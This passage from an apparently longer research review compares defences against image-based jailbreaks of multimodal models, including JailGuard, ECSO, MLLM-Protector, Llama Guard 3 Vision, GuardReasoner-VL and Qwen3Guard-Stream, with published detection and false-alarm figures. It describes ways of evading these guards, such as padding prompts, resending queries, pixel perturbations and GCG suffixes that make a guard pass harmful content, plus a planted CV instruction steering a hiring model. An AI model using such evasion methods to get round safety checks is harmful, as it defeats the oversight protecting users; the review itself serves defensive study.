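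The premise also held poorly for harmless queries on some models. When Weng and colleagues had six models refuse the queries that JailGuard flagged, every model's score on the ordinary image tasks in MM-Vet fell. The drop was small for LLaVA-1.6, from 0.305 to 0.298, but the 7B version of MiniGPT-4 fell from 0.227 to 0.044. A loss that large makes the defence unusable, although the default mix of alterations might have caused fewer false alarms than rotation alone.

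Current models may give steadier answers to altered harmless images and refuse more of the altered attacks. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this in text, where GPT-4o improved detection by 2% to 13% on 100 attacks, depending on the alteration. But the peer-reviewed version of their paper, published in December 2025, still uses MiniGPT-4 for its image tests, so it can't show whether the same is true of images.

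### Attackers who know the defence

Many jailbreak templates repeat the name of a character or a set of rules, so JailGuard alters sentences with frequent words more heavily. It counts how often each word occurs, picks the three sentences with the highest total count, and inserts or substitutes the string "[Mask]" five times as often in those sentences as elsewhere. JailGuard's adaptive test concerns this feature. An attacker who knows about it can add harmless sentences full of frequent words, so that most of the changes fall on the added sentences.

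Zhang and colleagues tested this on 200 text attacks against GPT-3.5. The targeted alterations focus on important sentences, while the random ones treat all parts of the prompt the same.

| Alteration | Original attacks detected | Adaptive attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted replacement | 90.0% | 84.0% |
| Targeted insertion | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| Random replacement | 82.0% | 80.0% |
| Random insertion | 80.0% | 78.5% |

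The largest drop was six percentage points, or 12 prompts. Targeted insertion, which the default text mix uses, had a drop of only three prompts. These results are reasonable evidence that padding a prompt doesn't defeat the defence, since JailGuard still makes random changes to the rest of the prompt.

The test included no images and targeted only the choice of sentences. It didn't test the premise that attacks are fragile. An attacker could look for an attack that still works after the alterations, for example by computing pixel changes on blurred and rotated versions of an image as well as on the original. If that succeeded, the eight answers would all be harmful but too similar for JailGuard to detect the attack.

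Robey and colleagues came closer to this in their adaptive test. GCG needs gradients, and SmoothLLM's random character changes don't provide usable ones, so the researchers computed suffixes against a substitute defence that does. These suffixes were no more successful against SmoothLLM than ordinary GCG suffixes. The result depends on how closely the substitute matches the real defence, and it is weak evidence about images.

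An attacker may also be able to exploit JailGuard's randomness by sending the same query again. If each attempt independently has a 12% chance of passing, at least one of five will pass about 47% of the time. JailGuard will catch some attacks almost every time, so the real figure could be lower. But an operator who judges each query separately would overestimate the protection against a persistent user.

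## ECSO and MLLM-Protector: judging the finished answer and replacing it

ECSO and MLLM-Protector are post-query defences, so unlike JailGuard they use the target model's answer to the user's actual query. Each checks the finished answer for harm and, if it finds any, generates a safer answer to send instead. ECSO uses the target model for every step, while MLLM-Protector adds two separately trained models.

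### How ECSO works

Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, introduced ECSO, which takes its name from the title. It needs no training and makes up to four calls to the target model. Here F is the target model, v the image, x the typed question, and each P a fixed prompt template:

1. The model answers as usual: y₁ = F(v, x).
2. The model receives the image, the question and its own answer, and replies yes or no to whether the answer is harmful, unsafe or unethical: s = F(v, P_judge(x, y₁)). If it replies no, the user gets y₁ and the process stops.
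3. If it replies yes, the model describes the image with the question in view: c = F(v, P_caption(x)).
4. The model answers again from the description, without the image, under an instruction to be harmless and ethical: y₂ = F(no image, P_answer(c, x)). The user gets y₂.

The description has to be written with the question in mind because a general caption can omit what the user asked about. In one example, the question depended on the positions of two elephants. A caption written for that question mentioned their positions and led to the right answer, while a general caption led to a wrong one.

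Answering again also helps when the model wrongly judges a harmless answer to be harmful, because the user still gets an answer based on the description. When Gou and colleagues replaced steps 3 and 4 with a fixed refusal, the MM-Vet score of LLaVA-1.5 fell only from 30.6 to 30.0, because false alarms were rare.

### Why removing the image can bring refusals back

Gou and colleagues tested the idea on VLSafe, which pairs 1,110 harmful typed questions with harmless images that aren't needed to answer them. With the images, four of the five models gave harmless answers only about 20% of the time, while without them all five did so close to 100% of the time. The typed questions were the same, so the images must have weakened the refusals.

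Their explanation is that image tokens move the input away from the kind of text on which the language model learned to refuse. This resembles the drift that Guo and colleagues measured in hidden states. ECSO removes the source of the drift, rather than correcting it, by passing on the image's content as text.

When the researchers kept the image in step 4 alongside the description, LLaVA's harmless rate on VLSafe (the share of answers judged harmless) fell from 91.8% to 85.6%. Much of the gain therefore comes from the description and the safety instruction, but removing the image adds to it. Removing the image also distinguishes ECSO from the self-refinement that *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) describes, in which a model repeatedly revises its answer using its own feedback.

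The restored refusals can only be as good as those of the underlying language model, which multimodal training may have weakened. Gou and colleagues tried using the language model from before that training for step 4. The harmless rate of InternLM-XComposer on VLSafe rose from 81.6% to 89.0%, but LLaVA's on MM-SafetyBench fell slightly. ECSO doesn't use the earlier model because the operator would have to keep a second language model in memory.

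### ECSO's results

The main tests covered five open models from 2023. GPT-4 judged the answers, and people checked its verdicts. The MM-SafetyBench columns below show the share of answers judged harmless when the images combined a picture with text. The last column shows how often the models flagged their own answers to ordinary MM-Vet questions as harmful.

| Model | MM-SafetyBench, no defence | MM-SafetyBench, ECSO | VLSafe, ECSO | False alarms on MM-Vet |
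|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 48.8% | 86.4% | 91.8% | 0.46% |
| ShareGPT4V-7B | 47.8% | 85.3% | 93.3% | 0.46% |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 43.9% | 80.6% | 76.8% | 1.10% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 52.5% | 83.4% | 95.9% | 4.59% |
| InternLM-XComposer-7B | 54.0% | 78.5% | 81.6% | 0.00% |

When the images contained only lettering, LLaVA's harmless rate rose from 48.1% to 90.3%. The paper gives lower averages for the undefended model, 31.7% and 32.1%, but these don't match its results for individual scenarios or its reported gains.

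Ordinary performance hardly changed. No model's MM-Vet score fell, and scores on MMBench, a multiple-choice test, fell by at most 0.6 points.

The MM-SafetyBench results cover only eight of the 13 scenarios, leaving out the five on politics and professional advice. The models seldom refused in those five even without an image, so ECSO had few refusals to restore. On mPLUG-Owl2, the average harmless rate in these five scenarios was 3.9% without ECSO and 3.6% with it.

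Gou and colleagues also tested the self-check separately, on 500 safe and 500 unsafe answers. The five models classified 86.9% to 96.6% of them correctly. Their accuracy was only 61.3% to 90.2% when they judged from the image and question alone, which is direct evidence for checking the answer.

The test was fairly easy, though. The safe answers all came from ordinary conversations about images, so a model could do well just by recognising dangerous subjects. LLaVA also wrote all 1,000 answers, so the other four models weren't judging their own answers.

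ECSO was less effective in practice than LLaVA's 95% accuracy on this test suggests. On the picture-and-lettering images, about 51% of LLaVA's answers were harmful without a defence and 14% were harmful with ECSO. If ECSO left the harmless answers harmless, it removed about 73% of the harmful ones. The remaining harmful answers either passed the self-check or came from the second attempt.

### How MLLM-Protector works

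In *MLLM-Protector* (2024), Pi, Han and colleagues first tried to train LLaVA-7B to refuse, using about 60,000 harmful image-and-text requests paired with harmless answers. After this training, attack success on rendered text rose from 61.1% to 63.6%, and LLaVA's MM-Vet score fell from 30.5 to 19.5. They concluded that recognising and correcting a harmful answer is easier than training a multimodal model not to write one.

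Their system therefore leaves the target model unchanged and adds two text models. The harm detector is based on OpenLLaMA-3B, a language model with three billion parameters. Pi and colleagues replaced its last layer, which normally scores possible next words, with one that gives a single score. The detector reads only the answer, not the question or the image.

For an answer a, let φ(a) be the detector's estimate of the probability that it is harmless, and let h be 1 for a harmless example and 0 for a harmful one. Training minimises the average of

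loss = −[h ln φ(a) + (1 − h) ln(1 − φ(a))]

If the detector gives a harmless answer a 0.9 probability of being harmless, the loss is about 0.11. If it gives that answer a probability of only 0.1, the loss is about 2.30, so confident mistakes have the largest effect on training.

The detector learned from about 370,000 examples:

- about 300,000 from SafeRLHF, a dataset of harmful questions with answers labelled harmful or harmless
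- about 20,000 question-and-answer pairs written by ChatGPT, with one acceptable and one harmful answer to each question
- 50,000 ordinary conversations from LLaVA's training data, labelled harmless

If the detector flags an answer, a rewriter based on LLaMA-7B takes that answer and the typed question and writes a replacement. It learned from the first two datasets to turn harmful answers into acceptable ones. In the examples Pi and colleagues gave ChatGPT, the acceptable answers are all refusals with a short reason. The rewriter may therefore often write a refusal suited to the question rather than repair the answer.

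### MLLM-Protector's results

On six MM-SafetyBench scenarios, MLLM-Protector reduced the attack success rate against LLaVA-7B from 61.1% to 6.7% for images of text and from 61.1% to 13.1% for images combining a picture with text. The main exception was pornography, where the rate for the combined images fell only from 53.2% to 42.2%. On FigStep's rendered text, the average rate fell from 79.3% to 6.3%.

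These tests favoured the detector because its training data included examples ChatGPT had written for five of the six scenarios. The results therefore don't show how well it recognises unfamiliar kinds of harm. It missed about 18% of the harmful answers in SafeRLHF data held back from training.

The detector also misclassified about 15% of harmless answers in a test set that included ordinary conversations about images. This is hard to reconcile with the small effect on LLaVA-7B's ordinary performance. Its MM-Vet score rose from 30.5 to 30.9, and its accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about images, fell from 62.0% to 60.8%. Many of the false alarms may have involved answers unlike those in these two tests, or the rewriter may have kept the useful content.

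Training on eight graphics processors took about one hour for the detector and three for the rewriter. An operator could save computing power by using a detector with 0.12 billion parameters, which averaged 89.9% accuracy on the same image test, compared with 92.4% for the three-billion-parameter version.

### Self-judgement and a trained detector against the three attack families

ECSO works without examples of harm, but its judge has the same gaps in knowledge as the model that wrote the answer. If the model doesn't recognise a substance as dangerous, it may explain how to make the substance and then approve that answer. A separate detector can catch this mistake, but only if it has learned to recognise that kind of harm from its training examples.

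A separate detector is also easier to adapt. Pi and colleagues point out that a medical service should allow sexual health advice that a service for children might block. An operator can train a different detector for each service without changing the target model.

A perturbed image can affect the first three steps of ECSO because the model receives the image in all of them. In one case that Gou and colleagues show on MiniGPT-4, the perturbed image led the model to write hate speech, and then to write more of it in step 3 instead of describing the image. ECSO still worked because the model recognised its first answer as harmful and refused once the image was gone. An adaptive attacker could try to compute pixel changes that also make the model reply "no" in step 2, which would stop ECSO before it removed the image.

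MLLM-Protector's detector never receives the pixels, so the noise can't influence it directly. An attacker would have to make the target model write a harmful answer in words that the detector accepts. Pi and colleagues report no tests with perturbed images, and ECSO's single example can't establish a success rate.

Text rendered in an image is the best-tested case, and both defences did well on it in the original experiments. When ECSO describes the image, it can copy the lettering into plain text, which the language model is more likely to refuse. MLLM-Protector doesn't need information about the image if the answer is openly harmful.

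Attacks that split the harmful intent between image and text are harder to catch, and detection depends on whether the answer reveals the danger. Gou and colleagues describe a user who sends a drawing of a bomb and asks how to make "this". ShareGPT4V first gave instructions, but under ECSO it judged them harmful, named the bomb in its description of the image and refused. MLLM-Protector could probably catch this too, because the instructions are harmful even without the image.

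In the rooftop example from SIUO, the encouraging reply about exploring new worlds contains nothing harmful by itself, so MLLM-Protector would probably pass it. ECSO's judge also receives the photograph and the question, so it could detect the danger. But the judge is the same model that missed the danger when writing the answer, and it may miss it again.

*DREAM* (2025) makes a similar criticism, arguing that existing defences assume models can naturally identify risks in mixed inputs. *Evolving Contextual Safety in Multi-Modal Large Language Models via Inference-Time Self-Reflective Memory* (2026) provides some support. It found that ECSO had limited success in preventing harmful answers on MM-SafetyBench++, a harder test of whether models take context into account.

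### Do post-query checks come too late?

The JailGuard team objected to post-query checks partly because they act only after the model has answered. *MT-JailBench* (2026) similarly describes such checks as mitigation, in contrast to prevention before the model answers.

The objection about computation is correct. To stop an attack, ECSO needs four model calls: the first answer, a yes-or-no self-check, a description of the image and a second answer. Ordinary questions need only the first two, far fewer than JailGuard's nine.

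*SafeSteer* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL produced 97.9 tokens per second on its own, 47.4 with MLLM-Protector and 29.0 with ECSO. MLLM-Protector's detector needs only one pass over each answer, so the slowdown probably depends heavily on how many answers go to the rewriter.

The objection does not apply to ECSO or MLLM-Protector, because both hold back the text answer until the check is complete. MLLM-Protector also replaces a flagged answer before the answer enters the conversation history, which keeps the model from building on the harmful text in later turns. But if the operator displays each word as the model writes it, the user may read harmful content before either check begins, so some systems screen partial answers.

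The objection also holds for a system that acts while it is answering. The JailGuard paper describes a hiring system that can email applicants automatically on the basis of a model's answer. That answer could still be checked before the email is sent. But if the model could send emails itself partway through its answer, rewriting the text afterwards wouldn't recall them.

Checking the answer in time doesn't help if the detector tests for the wrong property. For example, an instruction planted in a CV could make a hiring system's model reply "Hire him". A harm detector would not flag this reply, even though the attacker got the intended result.

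### Later tests and successors

The original results for both defences come from models that are now old. Zeng and colleagues repeated the comparison on LLaVA-1.5 and two newer models, and added their own defence, SafeSteer, which corrects an answer while the model is writing it. The FigStep and MM-SafetyBench columns show attack success rates.

| Model | Defence | FigStep | MM-SafetyBench | MM-Vet score |
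|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 42.8% | 37.6% | 31.0 |
| | ECSO | 25.4% | 26.6% | 27.9 |
| | MLLM-Protector | 34.4% | 35.2% | 22.4 |
| | SafeSteer | 23.4% | 30.4% | 27.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 35.2% | 15.1% | 57.5 |
| | ECSO | 25.4% | 12.7% | 16.1 |
| | MLLM-Protector | 14.6% | 8.0% | 39.0 |
| | SafeSteer | 1.8% | 1.8% | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | None | 12.6% | 2.7% | 46.6 |
| | ECSO | 13.2% | 2.9% | 47.5 |
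| | MLLM-Protector | 11.2% | 1.3% | 41.9 |
| | SafeSteer | 0.6% | 0.7% | 56.0 |

Both older defences did much worse on LLaVA in Zeng and colleagues' tests than in their original papers. This may be partly because the tests included the MM-SafetyBench scenarios on politics and advice, which the original headline results left out. The FigStep test also used a different judge, Llama Guard 3. Zeng and colleagues ran the older defences as baselines for their own, so mistakes in the set-up could also have lowered the scores.

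ECSO's MM-Vet score on Qwen2.5-VL particularly needs an independent check. The score fell from 57.5 to 16.1 with ECSO. Even if every replacement answer scored zero, ECSO would have had to replace at least about 70% of the useful answers to cause that drop. It had no such effect on the other two models, so a software fault is as plausible as a self-check that wrongly flags an unusual number of answers as harmful.

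Qwen3-VL already refused most of these attacks, and adding ECSO didn't reduce the number that still succeeded. The model may judge most of its remaining harmful answers to be safe, as would happen if it failed to recognise the same harms when answering and when checking its answers.

Other successors have also done better than ECSO. *ETA* (2024) evaluates safety and then steers the model towards a safer answer, using a separate model trained to score text. *GuardAlign* (2026) reports that ECSO helped only slightly in its tests, while ETA reduced unsafe answers from LLaVA-1.5-13B from 66.4% to 20.8%. GuardAlign's own method did better still, with rates below 16% on LLaVA-NeXT-8B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B, though these are also old models.

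## Llama Guard 3 Vision and GuardReasoner-VL: one guard model used on queries and on answers

ECSO and MLLM-Protector differ from the pre-query defences in too many ways for a comparison to isolate the benefit of checking the answer. Llama Guard 3 Vision and GuardReasoner-VL, which both accept images, allow a closer comparison because each can label either a query or an answer.

### How Llama Guard 3 Vision labels a conversation

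Llama Guard 3 Vision is a guard model from Meta. Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, describe how they trained it from Llama 3.2 Vision, a multimodal model with 11 billion parameters. Its input has four parts:

1. a numbered list of the categories that count as unsafe
2. an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the assistant's
3. the conversation, including the image
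4. the required output format

The guard outputs "safe", or "unsafe" with the numbers of the violated categories. An operator switches it from pre-query to post-query use by changing the instruction and adding the answer to the conversation.

The 13 categories follow a taxonomy from MLCommons, an AI benchmarking organisation. They are violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, and elections. Under an addition to the privacy rule for images, an answer that tries to identify a real person from a photograph is unsafe, even if it gives the wrong name.

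For the training data, people wrote queries to go with images, and Meta's Llama models wrote harmless answers and, when jailbroken, harmful ones. Human annotators or the much larger Llama 3.1 405B then labelled the examples. The team also added text-only examples from an earlier guard, each with a dummy image. The final set had 22,500 examples for labelling queries and 40,034 for labelling answers.

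During training, the team randomly removed categories that an example didn't violate and shuffled the category numbers. This taught the guard to apply the category list it receives instead of memorising a fixed one.

### Its scores on queries and answers

Chi and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3 Vision with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on Meta's internal test set. The two general-purpose models received the same categories but no special training.

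| Model | Labelling | Precision | Recall | F1 | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | queries | 0.891 | 0.623 | 0.733 | 0.052 |
| | answers | 0.961 | 0.916 | 0.938 | 0.016 |
| GPT-4o | queries | 0.544 | 0.843 | 0.661 | 0.485 |
| | answers | 0.579 | 0.788 | 0.667 | 0.243 |
| GPT-4o mini | queries | 0.488 | 0.943 | 0.643 | 0.681 |
| | answers | 0.526 | 0.820 | 0.641 | 0.313 |

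Llama Guard 3 Vision missed about 38% of harmful queries but only 8% of harmful answers, and it raised fewer false alarms on answers too. The F1 scores of the other two models barely changed, which might suggest that answers were no easier for them. But F1 depends on the share of items that are harmful, and that share differed between the two tasks. It follows from the published figures, where P is precision, R is recall and F is the false positive rate:

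harmful items / harmless items = P × F / (R × (1 − P))

For all three models, this gives a ratio of harmful to harmless items of 0.68 to 0.69 for queries and 0.42 to 0.43 for answers. About 41% of the queries and about 30% of the answers were therefore harmful. A lower share of harmful items reduces precision and F1, so the F1 scores understate the advantage of labelling answers.

Recall minus the false positive rate doesn't depend on this share. It rose from 0.57 on queries to 0.90 on answers for Llama Guard 3 Vision, from 0.36 to 0.55 for GPT-4o, and from 0.26 to 0.51 for GPT-4o mini. All three models were therefore better at telling harmful from harmless answers than harmful from harmless queries. The GPT figures are less certain because the GPT models sometimes refused to classify an item, and Chi and colleagues counted each refusal as an "unsafe" label.

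### Why queries are harder, and whether the items match

Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to ambiguity. If a user sends a photograph of several objects and asks "how do I buy this", the right label depends on which object the user means. The answer usually makes this clear by naming one, so they recommend labelling the answer in such cases.

The category definitions may also make answers easier to classify than queries. Meta defines every category by what a response contains, so a guard that labels a query has to predict what an answer would contain. The training set had nearly twice as many answer examples as query examples, which may have widened the gap.

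The test items for the two tasks can't have been fully matched, because their shares of harmful items differ. Some difference would arise even if both tasks used the same conversations, since a harmful query that the target model refuses has a harmless answer. Chi and colleagues don't report the size of the test set or how many conversations the two tasks share. If the harmful test answers came from jailbroken Llama models, as the training answers did, they may be more explicit than the partial or hedged answers that real attacks often get.

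A smaller test comes closer to a matched comparison because the guard apparently labelled both the query and the answer in each of 100 harmful conversations with images. The guard missed 21% of the queries and 6% of the answers, a recall gap of 15 percentage points, which is about half the gap in the main test.

On another 100 conversations, which had no images, the guard missed 4% of harmful queries and 16% of harmful answers, reversing the earlier result. This supports the ambiguity explanation, because a typed request usually names its subject. It also suggests that queries are harder to label than answers only when they include images. Llama Guard 3 Vision isn't intended for text-only conversations, though, and a guard built for them might give a different result.

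### Attacks on the guard itself

Chi and colleagues used the same two sets of 100 conversations to test adaptive attacks. For the conversations with images, they computed pixel changes that made a "safe" verdict more likely. For the text-only ones, they used GCG to compute a suffix with the same aim. The table shows the share of harmful items that the guard labelled safe.

| Change to the input | Queries labelled safe | Answers labelled safe |
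|---|---|---|
| Image conversations, no attack | 21% | 6% |
| Each pixel value changed by up to 8 out of 255 | 70% | 22% |
| Each pixel value changed by up to 128 out of 255 | 82% | 27% |
| Pixel values changed without limit | 82% | 27% |
| Text conversations, no attack | 4% | 16% |
| Suffix added to the query | 72% | 30% |
| Suffix added to the answer | not applicable | 75% |

Small pixel changes made Llama Guard 3 Vision miss most harmful queries, but it still caught 78% of harmful answers. Chi and colleagues conclude that it relies mainly on the answer's text when labelling answers, and the attacker has no direct control over that text. The image still has some influence because the guard, unlike MLLM-Protector's detector, receives it with both queries and answers.

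The suffix attack was much more effective when the suffix was in the answer. To put it there, an attacker would have to make the target model write a harmful answer followed by a particular string of characters, which would be difficult in practice.

These rates are close to a worst case for this guard because the attacker had its weights and already knew the harmful answer while computing the changes. The rates also don't measure attack success on the whole system, since an image that causes the guard to misclassify it may have no effect on the target model.

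To compare the two positions fairly, a researcher could run the same attacks twice, once with the guard on queries and once with it on answers, and count how many harmful answers reach the user each time. The guard's false positive rate would have to be the same in both runs. Chi and colleagues don't report such a test.

They recommend using the guard in both positions. If its errors on a query and its answer were independent, the small pixel changes would get about 15% of harmful conversations past both checks (0.70 × 0.22). The errors probably overlap, which would raise the figure, but it couldn't exceed 22% with the same images. Using both checks also gives a harmless conversation two chances to trigger a false alarm.

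### How GuardReasoner-VL reaches a verdict

Llama Guard 3 Vision outputs a verdict without an explanation. Liu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *GuardReasoner-VL*, trained a guard model to write out its reasoning before its verdict. The model receives the query and the answer, works through each in short steps, and then labels each as harmful or unharmful. It comes in versions with three and seven billion parameters, both built on Qwen2.5-VL.

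Training had two stages. The team first collected about 123,000 labelled examples: 63,799 with text only, 13,267 with an image only and 46,030 with both. GPT-4o was given the correct label for each example and wrote reasoning to justify it, in about five steps on average. The guard then learned to reproduce both the reasoning and the labels.

In the second stage, the guard learned by trial and error on about 12,000 difficult examples. The team ran it four times on each original example and kept those it got wrong every time. They also created new examples by joining two texts and merging two images, and labelled each result harmful if either original was. They used these combined examples to train the guard to find harmful content surrounded by harmless material.

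The guard made 16 attempts at each example, and training favoured the attempts with above-average rewards. The reward was

r = (s − 1) / min(l, β)²

Here s is the sum of 0.5 for each correct label, or zero if the output has the wrong format. The length of the reasoning, l, runs from 0 to 1, and β is a cap. Two correct labels give the maximum reward, 0, at any length. With one correct label and β = 1, the reward is −2 at half the maximum length and −0.5 at the full length. The penalty for a mistake is therefore smaller after longer reasoning, which encourages the guard to reason for longer on examples that are difficult for it.

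A variant, GuardReasoner-VL-Eco, sets β to 1/6, so the penalty stops shrinking at one-sixth of the maximum length. It generated 12% to 14% fewer tokens, and its F1 score was lower by about one point or less.

### GuardReasoner-VL's scores

The next table gives F1 scores as percentages. The text columns show averages over several test sets, weighted by size. SPA-VL supplies 3,282 image-and-text items for each task. The table also includes OpenAI's Moderation API, a remote service that checks text and images for categories such as hate, self-harm and violence.

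| Guard | Text queries | Text answers | SPA-VL queries | SPA-VL answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 79.9 | 79.4 | 85.6 | 73.2 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 78.8 | 78.8 | 86.5 | 71.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no guard training | 58.0 | 62.3 | 66.0 | 60.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 67.2 | 59.3 | 54.9 | 41.4 |
| OpenAI Moderation API | 35.3 | 16.7 | 63.0 | 47.2 |

On SPA-VL, every guard scored higher on queries than on answers, including Llama Guard 3 Vision, which had done much better on answers in Meta's test. Differences in the share of harmful items could explain much of this reversal. A guard with 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate would have an F1 of about 86 if 80% of the items were harmful, but only 76 if 40% were. Liu and colleagues don't report the shares or the false positive rates, so we can't tell from their results which task was easier.

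GuardReasoner-VL's query scores may also overstate how well it would perform as a pre-query check. Liu and colleagues define the task so that the guard receives the query and answer together, and the answer, which a pre-query check would not have, could help it label the query.

The comparison with other guards also favours GuardReasoner-VL, because its training data included half of SPA-VL's training set. Liu and colleagues report an average lead of 19.27 points over the next-best model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which is the base model they trained to make their guard. The lead therefore shows that the training worked, but not that the reasoning was responsible. They also tested training without reasoning, which gave worse results.

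The Moderation API's low text scores partly reflect a difference in what it detects. It scored 79.0 on queries from OpenAI's own moderation dataset but only 9.6 on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. It may recognise hateful or violent language more reliably than a calmly worded request for dangerous help.

In *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that requests spread over many images almost always passed the Moderation API, and that attack success stayed high even when GuardReasoner-VL filtered the inputs.

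### What the reasoning costs

Na (2026), in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, timed GuardReasoner-VL-3B on a single graphics card. The model wrote about 238 tokens and took 10.12 seconds per verdict. Na's own guard, ResponseGuard, passes the query, answer and image through a two-billion-parameter model once and converts the result into a probability of harm, without generating any text. This takes 67.6 milliseconds, plus about 88 milliseconds if there is an image.

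Na trained ResponseGuard on the same examples as GuardReasoner-VL, but without the written reasoning. Its average F1 was slightly higher than GuardReasoner-VL-3B's on answers (77.3 against 76.6) but lower on queries (75.9 against 78.7), mainly because of the two test sets with images.

Reasoning may help more with queries because the guard has to infer what the user wants, while a harmful answer usually contains the evidence of harm. But the two guards have different base models, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning. Na suspects that the image gap comes from the image encoders, which are frozen in both guards, but didn't test this by training one.

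Na also found signs that the reasoning has little effect on the verdict. When GuardReasoner-VL reasoned again about the same input, its verdict changed in only 2.5% of text cases and 7.8% of image cases. Verdicts with longer reasoning weren't more accurate either. This fits the training data, which Liu and colleagues produced by having GPT-4o explain verdicts it already had.

The written verdict also makes false alarms harder to control. Almost all of GuardReasoner-VL's verdict probabilities were close to 0 or 1, so an operator has little room to adjust the threshold. With the false positive rate limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall.

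A ten-second delay matters more for answers than for queries, because a guard runs only once on a query but has to run repeatedly to check an answer as the model writes it. ResponseGuard is fast enough to run after every sentence. It stopped 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but it also interrupted 28.5% of harmless ones, which is too many for ordinary use. Na suggests reserving slow reasoning for ambiguous queries and using a fast guard on every answer.

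### Whether the gap persists in later guards

Meta's next guard, Llama Guard 4, has 12 billion parameters and checks both queries and answers, according to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*. The model card hosted by NVIDIA says it roughly matches or exceeds the Llama Guard 3 models on both tasks. But Llama Guard 4's published scores cover only answers, so any comparison between its performance on queries and on answers has to come from other researchers.

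Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ProGuard*, tested several guards on BeaverTails-V, a set of image-and-text queries with answers. They included their own guard, ProGuard, which also reasons before giving its verdict. The scores are F1 percentages.

| Guard | Queries | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 41.9 | 66.6 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 44.5 | 62.8 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 80.5 | 66.1 |
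| ProGuard-7B | 88.4 | 83.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 76.0 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 75.3 | 63.5 |

Llama Guard 4 also has this gap, scoring 18 points higher on answers than on queries, but GuardReasoner-VL and ProGuard did better on queries. Every guard labelled the same test items, so the mix of items can't fully explain the difference. Training probably matters too, because GuardReasoner-VL and ProGuard were trained on many image-and-text queries labelled harmful, and some of ProGuard's came from BeaverTails-V itself.

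High query scores on this test may also conceal false alarms, because Yu and colleagues describe all the queries in BeaverTails-V as unsafe.

*GuardReasoner-Omni* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extended the reasoning approach to video and audio. Its seven-billion-parameter guard averaged 92.4 on queries with images and 70.6 on answers. Llama Guard 4 again scored slightly higher on answers (42.7) than on queries (38.8).

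The query and answer scores in that comparison aren't directly comparable, because the query score is an average over five test sets and the answer score comes only from SPA-VL. Four of the five query sets also come from collections that supplied training data for GuardReasoner-Omni. Differences in set-up affect the scores too. GuardReasoner-VL-7B scored 63.4 on SPA-VL answers in this study, nearly ten points below its score in the original paper.

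Newer tests examine false alarms more directly. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) evaluates guards on text-and-image queries and answers separately, and adds 550 harmless multimodal inputs. *Omni-UBench* (2026) pairs harmless requests with the typical wording of multimodal jailbreaks. Several guards, including one from the GuardReasoner family, flagged many of these requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a false positive rate of 37%.

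In another test, *Omni-UBench* replaced the harmful content with meaningless material, and Qwen2.5-Omni-3B still flagged 99% of the text-and-image inputs. High recall on harmful queries can therefore come from recognising their format.

Some multimodal models write out their reasoning before the answer, which gives a guard more text to check. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) presents a guard trained to detect unsafe content in that reasoning. It averaged an F1 of 93.1 on four test sets, compared with 79.6 for Llama Guard 4 and 73.3 for Llama Guard 3 Vision. The two Llama Guard models weren't trained specifically for this task, so their lower scores don't measure how well they check ordinary answers.

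## Qwen3Guard and Constitutional Classifiers: screening an answer as it is written

Llama Guard 3 Vision and GuardReasoner-VL both accept images, but a guard that checks answers may not need to. Even an attacker who hides a harmful request in a picture usually wants an answer that a person can read and use. If the target model replies with working instructions for a weapon, they are text whether the request arrived as typed words, lettering in an image, pixel noise or a photograph, so a text classifier can judge the answer without interpreting the image.

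This readable-answer argument holds only if the classifier can read the answer and the harm is apparent from the text. MLLM-Protector's detector relied on both conditions, but it ran only after the answer was finished. Qwen3Guard-Stream and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers check an answer while the target model is writing it, so an operator can display the first words immediately and still stop the rest.

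### A small text guard against requests hidden in images

The most direct evidence for the argument comes from *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues, ICML 2026), which found that harmful intent implied by images could get past the safety training of recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Azulay and colleagues then ran the smallest version of Qwen3Guard-Stream, a text-only guard with 0.6 billion parameters, on the answers to one of their four attacks, which encodes the request in picture symbols. The guard flagged most of the answers that complied with the request, labelling them "unsafe" or "controversial", and rarely flagged refusals. They attribute the misses partly to the guard's small size and partly to mistakes by the three models that had judged which answers complied.

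This is good evidence that a guard doesn't have to decode a picture to catch the harmful output it leads to, but the test was fairly easy. The attack has the target model write out the decoded request before answering, so the text usually contained the request in plain words. Another of the four attacks instructs the model not to restate what it has inferred, which would leave less evidence in the text for the guard to detect.

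The attacker also didn't try to evade the guard, for example by asking for a disguised answer. A low flag rate on refusals doesn't show that the false positive rate would be low in ordinary use, because refusals are short and similar to one another, while a harmless answer about medicine or chemistry can resemble a harmful one.

### How Qwen3Guard-Stream labels each token

Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, describe two kinds of guard, each with 0.6, 4 or 8 billion parameters. The generative kind writes a verdict on a complete query or answer, much like Llama Guard 3 Vision. The streaming kind adds two small classifiers to the last layer of a Qwen3 language model, one for queries and one for answers. It works in four steps:

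1. The user's query goes to the target model and the guard at the same time. The guard labels it after the last token, and the operator's system decides whether to continue.
2. The target model starts its answer, and each new token goes to the guard.
3. The guard labels the token safe, controversial or unsafe, using everything up to that point.
4. The system flags the answer once two tokens in a row are controversial or unsafe.

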